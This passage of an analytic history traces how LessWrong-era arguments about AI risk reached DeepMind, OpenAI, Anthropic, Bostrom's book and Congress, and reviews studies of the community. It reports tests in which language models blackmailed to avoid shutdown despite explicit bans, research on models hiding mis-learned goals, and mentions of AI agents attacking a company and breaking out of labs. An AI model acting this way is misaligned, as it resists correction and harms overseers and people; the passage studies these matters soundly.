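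The texts therefore support Yudkowsky and Bensinger's narrow claim that they had not predicted a superintelligence would misunderstand people. Bensinger argued in a 2013 essay that it would understand them. The texts also support Barnett's claim that the institute treated specification as a serious problem in its own right. The texts do not fit the later suggestion that motivation had always been nearly the whole problem.

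A remark from 2010 helps to explain how both sides could feel misread. Yudkowsky praised someone's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If he believed it, he would have expected a machine that understood people to be almost powerful enough to take over, leaving its makers very little time to use its understanding. The reviewer of Barnett's post described the change similarly. He recalled that in 2007 LessWrong's members thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values, and that it would kill everyone first, whereas by 2023 a language model had extracted a rough version without killing anyone.

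### How good a judge has to be

Barnett's critics also doubted that a judge as good as an ordinary person would be good enough, because the more plans an AI searches, the more accurate the judge has to be. Suppose one plan in every million is terrible but gets top marks from the judge. Someone who submits ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. An AI that examines a hundred million plans will find about a hundred, and because it is looking for top marks, it is likely to choose one of them.

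Another commenter argued that current models don't know what is good in the sense Yudkowsky intended, which includes what people would conclude after long reflection. Barnett had anticipated this objection. He pointed out that the story of the burning building requires only judgements that its user could already make. He treated CEV as something to hope for in an ideal world, and noted that Yudkowsky had set a far lower minimum, an AI that does not kill everyone. This answers the demand for perfect values well, but it doesn't solve the problem of search, since even a low minimum can fail if the AI looks hard enough for exceptions.

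Engineers have found a way to use a model's understanding in its own training. In Anthropic's method of "constitutional AI", a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and engineers then train it on the rewritten answers. In the care home, this would be like using the AI's prediction of the managers' answer to train its choices. Bensinger's seed AI could not have been trained this way, because it did not yet understand enough English. But the method rewards good answers only in the cases that come up during training, so engineers still have to find out how the model behaves in others.

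### Forbidding blackmail

A year after his post, Barnett still held his view but regretted his careless wording. He restated his point in terms of how AIs act, writing that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. This brings him closer to Loosemore, who had objected to the same picture of a literal-minded machine.

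*Fear not super intelligence fear scaled super idiocy*, a polemical LessWrong post, describes tests in which language models threatened to release personal data to avoid being shut down. When the testers told a model in plain words not to blackmail anyone, it resorted to blackmail less often but did not stop. The account is second-hand, and a test that provokes blackmail is weak evidence of how often models would do it in normal use. Still, the remaining cases are hard to blame on a badly written order, because the testers had named the act they were forbidding.

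The result does not fit the slogan about the genie perfectly either. The ban made a difference, whereas a machine with no concern for its instructions would have ignored it unless obeying happened to serve its goals. The model sometimes obeyed the ban and sometimes overrode it, so the ban seems to have worked like one of Loosemore's weak constraints. He had expected a large number of such constraints to keep a machine safe.

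The post attributes the blackmail to stupidity. It argues that the models did not really understand what they were doing and that nobody should credit them with secret plans. If so, they failed to apply a simple order but could still write a working threat, which is the kind of combination Loosemore had asked his opponents to explain.

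## How people and ideas moved from the forums to laboratories, books and politics

While LessWrong's members argued about whether a superintelligence would misinterpret its instructions, some people who had followed the same debates set out to build one. The clearest example is Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He had worked at Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, and the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his research on machine intelligence.

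### Legg, the Singularity Summits and DeepMind

Legg knew the institute's strategy and rejected it. In a 2009 blog post he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only one centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and that "betting on one horse" would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm. It would back several teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team came close to success. That Halloween he spoke to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides, which set out a scenario set about a decade in the future.

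In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg answered a questionnaire for AI researchers from XiXiDu, the donor who had challenged the institute the year before. Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI arriving at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

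The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that their work included publishing to gain prestige and "evangelism", which meant interesting more people so that the institute could later assemble a team to build a Friendly AI. The evangelism also helped a team outside the institute, as DeepMind's early money came through the institute's Singularity Summit, which began in 2006.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, to the investor Peter Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, Hassabis started a conversation with him about chess, which they both loved. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, which was DeepMind's first major investment. *Book Review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and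 introduced him to Yudkowsky there.

The introduction is therefore well documented, but DeepMind might have managed without it. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he would probably have looked for another way to reach Thiel. Still, few investors wanted to hear about general AI in 2010. In a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that his plan to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else" confused people. Thiel had been funding the institute's work for years and needed less explanation.

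*Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, says that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, but that by late 2012 he found AI too expensive and too mainstream and refused to put in more. If so, the connection mattered most for about two years. The post also quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its hope that a single project would build the first superintelligence safely. He imagined elite scientists working together at a secluded research centre.

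### The donors

Thiel was the institute's best-known donor, and one supporter claimed he had given it more than everyone else combined. He may have donated without accepting its conclusions, as Karnofsky suspected in 2012. In lectures in 2025, Thiel described the Antichrist as someone who wants to stop science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, is better evidence that the institute changed minds. When he debated its merits with Karnofsky of GiveWell in May 2011, he said it was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing out this problem was by far its most important contribution. He admitted knowing little about its research. He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He also quoted Moshe Looks, who worked on general AI at Google and had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers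 should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

That August Tallinn presented the argument at a conference of physicists in Copenhagen. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by someone in the audience, describes a nice, well-dressed man who was worried that AI would wipe people out. The blogger wanted to say something intelligent to him but knew little about the topic. Tallinn co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, in 2014. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He traces his interest in AI risk back to the institute.

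The institute later found new donors among people who had become rich from cryptocurrency. In 2021 an anonymous donor from this group gave it about $15.6 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million the same year.

### What OpenAI's founders said

*The end is nigh*, an article by Alton in *The Spectator*, repeats the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman wrote this on Twitter in February 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded. He also suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up general AI and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The compliment was partly a taunt, because Yudkowsky was by then telling everyone to stop developing the technology.

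In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, the researcher Dario Amodei and Muehlhauser, who then directed Yudkowsky's institute. In May he emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public in a lawsuit years later.

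Metz and colleagues give more weight to rivalry. At Musk's birthday party that July, Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital minds, and the two stopped speaking soon afterwards. Musk had also lost his stake in DeepMind when Google bought it. OpenAI was founded within months of the party. But ideas and rivalry are hard to separate, because Musk and Page were quarrelling about whether machines would destroy humanity. Musk had begun to worry about this around 2012, when Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars, and in 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers. The forums' arguments reached Musk through other people, and his anger at Google helps explain why he acted on them by founding a competitor.

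Amodei, who led a group out of OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, had known the institute's arguments for a decade and doubted them. On the 2011 call, Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". The call is therefore poor evidence that the institute's ideas persuaded him.

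### What Bostrom took and what he added

*Superintelligence* did more than any other book to carry these arguments to people who had never visited the forums. Bostrom had taken part in the debates since the mid-1990s, so some of the ideas he drew from them were originally his. His acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky, Hanson, Sandberg, Shulman, Christiano and Roko Mijic, along with Legg, Hassabis, Musk, Tallinn and academics such as Stuart Russell and Derek Parfit. He lists Muehlhauser among those who sent especially detailed comments. An acknowledgement shows only that someone talked to the author, but Bostrom also cites Yudkowsky's work on particular points, including the claim that people overrate the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, who would be close neighbours on a scale that included all possible minds.

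| Topic | Earlier version on the forums | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | The 2008 debate with Hanson | An equation that separates effort from difficulty |
| Intelligence without good values | The park benches of 1998, later paperclips | A named thesis, "orthogonality", with stated exceptions |
| Literal-minded goals | The smiley faces | A class of failures, "perverse instantiation", alongside others |
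| Value target | CEV | A comparison with moral rightness and moral permissibility |
| Safer kinds of AI | Boxed AIs, tool AI | Separate treatment of oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools |

His equation for takeoff is

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI's ability is 100, the effort is 10 and the recalcitrance is 2, ability rises by 10/2, or 5 points a year. If the AI does the work itself, its effort grows with its ability. At an ability of 200 the effort is 20, and with the same recalcitrance ability rises by 10 points a year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance has doubled to 4, ability still rises by only 5. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about both parts of this fraction without separating them. Bostrom also distinguished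 the AI's own effort from that of its makers and the rest of the world, and called the point where the AI contributes more than everyone else the "crossover". He leaned towards a fast or moderate takeoff, but he had no better measurements of recalcitrance than Yudkowsky and Hanson did.

Bostrom also brought in evidence from outside the community. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists, and the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. About 170 people replied, under a third of those asked, and some had attended conferences on general AI, so they may have taken the idea more seriously than most of the field. Even so, the survey showed that internet amateurs were not the only people who expected human-level AI.

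The book's tone and its publisher, Oxford University Press, also helped. Bostrom hedged his claims, used little of LessWrong's vocabulary and did not ask readers to fund anything. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he granted that most existing AI was specialised and that experimental systems with general intelligence were too slow for practical use. He also named extinction among the risks of a superintelligence, and a reader could accept both statements without joining a group.

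Some academics were unconvinced. In a 2015 review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested that a simple safeguard would be to choose some admirable people who have died and instruct the AI to do nothing they would have seriously objected to. A language model given a similar instruction, a ban on blackmail, obeyed it only some of the time. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, asked fellows of the main American association for AI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said never and about two-thirds said in more than 25 years. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that a danger can deserve work even if it is more than 25 years away.

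Russell is the best evidence that academics would have raised the subject anyway. In 1995, five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, Russell and Peter Norvig asked in their textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Although Russell came to the question independently, he took some of the detail from the institute. The textbook's 2009 edition cited Yudkowsky's argument that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machines will learn.

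### The Alignment Forum and peer review

Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy (2013) that he wanted to gather people who would do research themselves rather than influence others. LessWrong suited this poorly because technical posts competed for attention with essays on diet and dating. From 2015 the institute ran a small separate forum for its mathematical work, but researchers at companies and universities mostly wrote elsewhere.

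LessWrong's new team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 to bring alignment researchers together. Moderators decide who may post there, which gives specialists a place to work apart from the open discussion on LessWrong. Every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and moderators can move good comments to the forum. The forum launched with three series of posts. The institute wrote about AIs that are part of the world they reason about, Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote about training powerful AIs with the help of weaker ones, and Rohin Shah of Russell's centre at Berkeley wrote about learning human values.

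Nobody has to approve a post before it appears, so an author can publish a half-finished idea and get objections within hours. A journal would take months and probably reject it. But nobody has to answer objections to a post, and most of the people who vote and comment share the author's assumptions. A journal referee may know little about the subject, but may also question those assumptions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, is an example of how an idea could move from the forum to peer-reviewed research. They published it on the forum in parts and also released it as a paper, without waiting for a journal. They argued that training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its trainers rewarded. A team led by Lauro Langosco later tested a related failure by training an AI to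 collect a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to go right instead of to find the coin. The team presented this work at a leading machine learning conference in 2022, after peer review.

The experiment supports the argument that an AI's goal can go wrong while its abilities survive, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would hide a wrong goal from its trainers, as Hubinger's group feared it might. Hubinger developed these ideas further while working at Yudkowsky's institute and then moved to Anthropic, which makes him one of the clearest examples of a person who carried the forums' arguments into a laboratory.

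### From *Time* to Congress

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing.

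Yudkowsky's institute announced in early 2024 that it would put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, which reversed what he had told Open Philanthropy. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that engineers train modern AIs rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose what such an AI will end up wanting. This resembles the argument about learned goals. The rest of their case, that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would kill everyone, goes back to Yudkowsky's essays of 2008.

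Advances in AI explain much of the public's new interest. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for two decades, but most politicians took notice only after people could talk to a capable machine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, saying that the performance of recent language models had changed his mind. That July, the witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI were Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, so senators could hear the argument without knowing about LessWrong.

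The vocabulary had spread too. By August 2026 Hassabis was saying that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Axios defined the term as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Vinge's limit on forecasting. Kurzweil had also made the word famous with a bestseller in 2005, so the forums were not solely responsible for its spread.

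On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked at OpenAI until July and moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he found the company's safety work earnest but no longer believed that any company could build AI systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He accused both firms of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

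Coxon's argument belongs to the tradition that runs from I. J. Good through the forums, since the danger he described comes from machines that improve themselves. But in his posts he relied on what colleagues had told him in private and on recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, and did not name Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon the same week, has a firmer link to the forums. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, for which Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

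Members of Congress responded to the Anthropic researcher's posts within a day. In International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "highly concerning" and said Musk had told him the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20%. Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll in which most Americans wanted to ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu called the researcher's resignation "exhibit number 739" for his bill to require a kill switch, and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to models that were "breaking out of their labs".

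Only Cruz's remark can be traced back towards the forums, through Musk and the people who had alarmed him. Trahan had a more immediate reason, and a poll gives any politician a reason to act. The practical result was also uncertain. International Business Times reported that Cruz and Sanders were working on separate legislation, while The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported a few days later that three senators from opposite ends of the debate were backing the same legislation.

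### The charge of hastening the race

Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Metz and colleagues had described the same paradox in 2023, reporting that the people most worried about AI were among those most determined to build it. In remarks summarised by Wharton, Metz attributed this partly to ambition and ego. Critics of the forums blame them for starting the race. Ambitious people learned from the forums that whoever builds the first superintelligence will decide the future, and Yudkowsky helped one of the first serious projects find funding.

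An invented example shows how the belief can produce a race among people who all want to be careful. Each of two laboratories thinks it would have a 60% chance of building a safe superintelligence if it worked alone and unhurried, and that its rival would have 30%. A race would lower each chance by 10 points, and either might finish first. If one laboratory stays out, it expects a safe result 30% of the time. If it joins, it expects

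½ × 50% + ½ × 20% = 35%

Joining the race looks responsible to a laboratory with a low opinion of its rival, but the reasoning is sound only if that opinion is correct. Most people find it easy to hold such an opinion, and the rival makes the same calculation. If both laboratories are as careful as each believes itself to be, the race has cut the chance of safety from 60% to 50%.

One reply is that the money would have come anyway. In late 2012 Hinton and two students, who had trained a neural network to recognise objects, put themselves up for auction. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Google won at $44 million. Nobody needed a Singularity Summit to see the value of their work. The auction is strong evidence that companies would have competed over AI in the 2010s, but weaker evidence that they would have pursued general AI, which DeepMind had announced as its goal when few others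 would.

Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, denied any contradiction in building a technology to reduce its dangers. DeepMind used its position in the sale to make Google promise that there would be no military uses and that an independent board would oversee general AI. The board first met in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. Yudkowsky has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying an early spirit of cooperation among the few people who were serious about general AI.

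Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer of his book disagrees, because hostile countries have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons, and because Altman and Musk started competing for reasons that had little to do with China. The reviewer also says that OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Leaders of both companies had worried publicly about AI's dangers.

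In 2011, Legg told XiXiDu that too few people were aware of the risks, but that awareness "could well be a double edged sword", because companies and governments that secretly panicked might start an arms race.

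## What studies of the community have found

Most of the evidence about the forums comes from members, former members and declared opponents. Academics have also studied the wider community that grew out of the forums. Some examined how it recruits and works, while others counted its publications or interpreted its texts. LessWrong's members have surveyed themselves since 2009.

### An ethnography of AI safety

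Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, often met members of this community at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were tightly clustered but not necessarily mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to AI safety and to effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Ahmed wanted to know how the money would affect such a close-knit group. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and she recalled that they treated it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it.

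*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these reinforce one another, it imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student encounters the same ideas at each step and ends up in a position to spread them.

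Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises the mechanisms in Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography as close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These could lead everyone to think alike. But the ethnographers chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusual. Physicists, for example, also have jargon, prizes and friends who review their work. A description of how a belief spreads also can't show whether people would have rejected it in a more open setting.

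Interviews offer a partial check on whether members think alike. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer questioned 17 researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. Many expected the first human-level AI to resemble a larger language model with added abilities, but some thought it would take major breakthroughs. They still named an AI that escapes control and takes over as the danger more often than any other. The interviewer admitted the selection was biased, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part, so the most pessimistic group was missing.

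Ahmed also met people wearing things like effective altruism T-shirts who told her that they really liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. This fits her emphasis on social ties, but it also makes membership a poor guide to what someone believes. The people she studied showed little interest in her work. When a reader reposted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments, mostly about how hard the text was to read.

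### What members said about themselves

Scott Alexander ran LessWrong's first survey in 2009 and received 166 responses, 160 of them from men. The median age was 25. Later surveys had 1,636 respondents in 2013, 3,083 in 2016, when the survey also went out to readers of related blogs, and 558 in 2023. In 2013, men still made up nearly nine-tenths of respondents, and computing was the most common occupation. In the early 2010s, about a fifth of respondents said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and many others had followed a link from another blog.

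By 2011, the politics of LessWrong's users had moved away from the libertarianism of the Extropians list. About a third of respondents to that year's survey called themselves libertarians, but liberals and socialists together outnumbered them by almost two to one.

Respondents also disagreed about the danger from AI. When asked in the 2013 survey which danger was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, about 23% chose an engineered pandemic, the most common answer, and about 14% chose unfriendly AI. The deadline makes this result harder to interpret, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2120 could consider it the greatest danger and still choose something else. In 2014 the median respondent expected a singularity around 2090.

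These figures cover only people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire, so they do not describe LessWrong's readers as a whole. In a forum of 10,000 readers, for example, 1,000 might be very worried about AI. If 40% of the worried readers respond but only 10% of the others do, 400 of the 1,300 respondents will be very worried. That is 31% of respondents, compared with 10% of all readers. A bigger sample with the same response rates would have the same error.

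Respondents also choose which questions to answer. In 2013, fewer than a third gave an IQ score, and those who did reported an average of about 138. People with high scores are more likely to remember and report them. The surveys miss former members as well.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination. They searched papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from each field, had a language model discard irrelevant results, and kept 6,442 papers. They sorted authors into safety, ethics and a mixed group whose papers matched keywords from both lists. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one field.

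The figure needs care. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side, and both numbers are lower than the overall one. All three are correct if, for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

277 / (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%

214 / (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

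This calculation leaves out collaborations with mixed authors, who have touched on both subjects and make up 51% of the regularly publishing authors in the network. The headline figure therefore seems to describe only specialists. Specialists do tend to collaborate within their own field, since only about half of their collaborations would stay within one field if they chose co-authors without regard to it.

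Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9%. Most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers, which would happen even without a quarrel between the fields.

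One study measured the links between two fields by co-authorship rather than citations, because a citation may mean anything from admiration to a complaint. This measure misses researchers who learn a lot from the other field without writing with anyone in it. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, so much of the work that grew out of LessWrong is missing. An earlier project by Jan Kirchner and colleagues (2022) included the forums and found a fast-growing field with several subfields that preferred different ways of publishing.

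### What reaches the conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defined safety more narrowly, in a way closer to the concerns of the forums. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

| Main subject | Papers | Share of the 2,182 safety papers |
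|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or how models work inside | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking models to find faults | 422 | 19.3% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Theory of ideal agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |

The subjects that the forums argued about most are near the bottom of the table. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate would have belonged in the last row. Researchers may have lost interest in these subjects or may publish on them elsewhere, and a count of conference papers can't distinguish between the two. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they publish elsewhere. It says that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities, which let them avoid academia's problems but perhaps lost them some of its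 strengths.

Silva's main concern is whose safety counts. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the classifier usually counted social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. Silva acknowledged this and separately checked the wording of all 254 papers about race. Only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The study covers only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text.

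According to Silva, this narrow definition matters because companies have adopted it. Most of their published safety frameworks set limits on loss of control and on help with weapons and cyberattacks, but only NVIDIA's and Cohere's have a comparable limit on discrimination.

Critics in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention from harms that people suffer now. Silva's figures give this claim mixed support. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and their share stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety did not grow by displacing them overall. But at the machine learning and language conferences, their share fell to 4.2%. Counts of papers can't show where funders and politicians would otherwise have turned their attention.

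### The community as religion and as story

Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, reads the basilisk affair as "implicit religion", the scholar Edward Bailey's term for secular commitments that organise people's lives much as a faith does. The affair's religious parallels include an all-powerful judge, a demand for sacrifice, punishment after death, and a text that the authorities suppressed.

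Bailey's idea applies to people who don't think of themselves as religious, so it could describe this community even though most members would reject the description. A large majority of survey respondents had no religion. But the idea also fits football supporters and political activists, who organise their lives around a commitment too, so it does little to explain why this community believed what it did. Most of those who read Roko's argument rejected it, and they did so by finding faults in its premises. The community's resemblance to a religion also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

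Singler makes the same separation in later work. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) studied two long conversations that Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He began one with a prompt first posted on LessWrong, which invites the model to whisper because nobody will see. In the other, the model played Maitreya, the future Buddha. Shanahan and Singler traced the imagery to scriptures, science fiction, obscure academic movements and online communities, and pointed out that they could do this without deciding whether the model was conscious.

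The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021) treats transhumanist writing as stories about historical change. She took part of her title from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. Her approach suits the 1998 debate, in which More predicted a surge that left more room for markets and laws than the sudden break Yudkowsky predicted. But close reading gives more attention to eloquent leaders than to the many people who posted once and left, and a forecast that makes a good story may also be correct.

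### TESCREAL and eugenics

In the harshest criticism, a 2024 paper, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build general AI comes from a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of transforming the universe through technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In their view, these ideologies continue the eugenics of the early twentieth century because they involve ranking minds by intelligence and seeking to replace humanity with something better. They also argued that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction each make the other seem more urgent.

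Some of the historical links are well established. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom claimed on the Extropians list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in the same message. He apologised in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. Torres also belonged to the movement for ten years and worked on AI safety.

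The causal claims are weaker. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all emerged directly from this movement, and that both Hassabis and Legg had a fairly extensive history in it before they founded DeepMind. Legg did have such a history, but Hassabis's biographer thought Hassabis had never belonged to the Singularity crowd. Torres added that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". But Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, long before most of the movements in the acronym existed. The smaller claim that the bundle explains why certain investors paid for such work early may well be true.

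The acronym also joins people who want opposite things. Goertzel wants to build general AI as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky would bomb data centres to prevent it. Torres could correctly reply that both believe superintelligence will decide the fate of the world, but a label that covers both men can't explain why they disagree about building it. People can also believe in better minds without ranking races, though Bostrom's message shows that the two sometimes went together on the list.

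### Does it matter where the warning came from?

The press took up this question in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist subculture, which gives him a closer connection to the forums than his posts suggested. The site's writer described the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism as a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and said their popularity among people who fear AI gave him pause. But he added that "we can’t go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL is his abbreviation for the three movements). In a follow-up, the site remarked that these people seemed to be everywhere, both among those building AI and among those warning about it.

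The writer was right that a bad origin doesn't make a claim false, but it can make a warning weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose also that a member of the community has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, because all his friends believe AI is dangerous. His warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. A warning from an outsider who had a 50% chance of issuing one if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't should raise the estimate to about 36%.

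This is a reason to give extra weight to people such as Hinton, who came to the subject late, and less weight to reassurance from anyone whose salary depends on selling AI. It applies only to testimony, because when Yudkowsky or Hanson sets out an argument in full, a reader can check the steps without knowing who their friends are.

### Proposed rules for research

Most readers can't check an experiment on a company's private model, so they have to rely on whoever ran it. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for such research. Among other things, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, keep a list of what they don't know, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. The requirements grow with the stakes, so someone exploring an idea, as in most forum posts, would mainly have to label conjecture as conjecture, while a company that used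 a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles.

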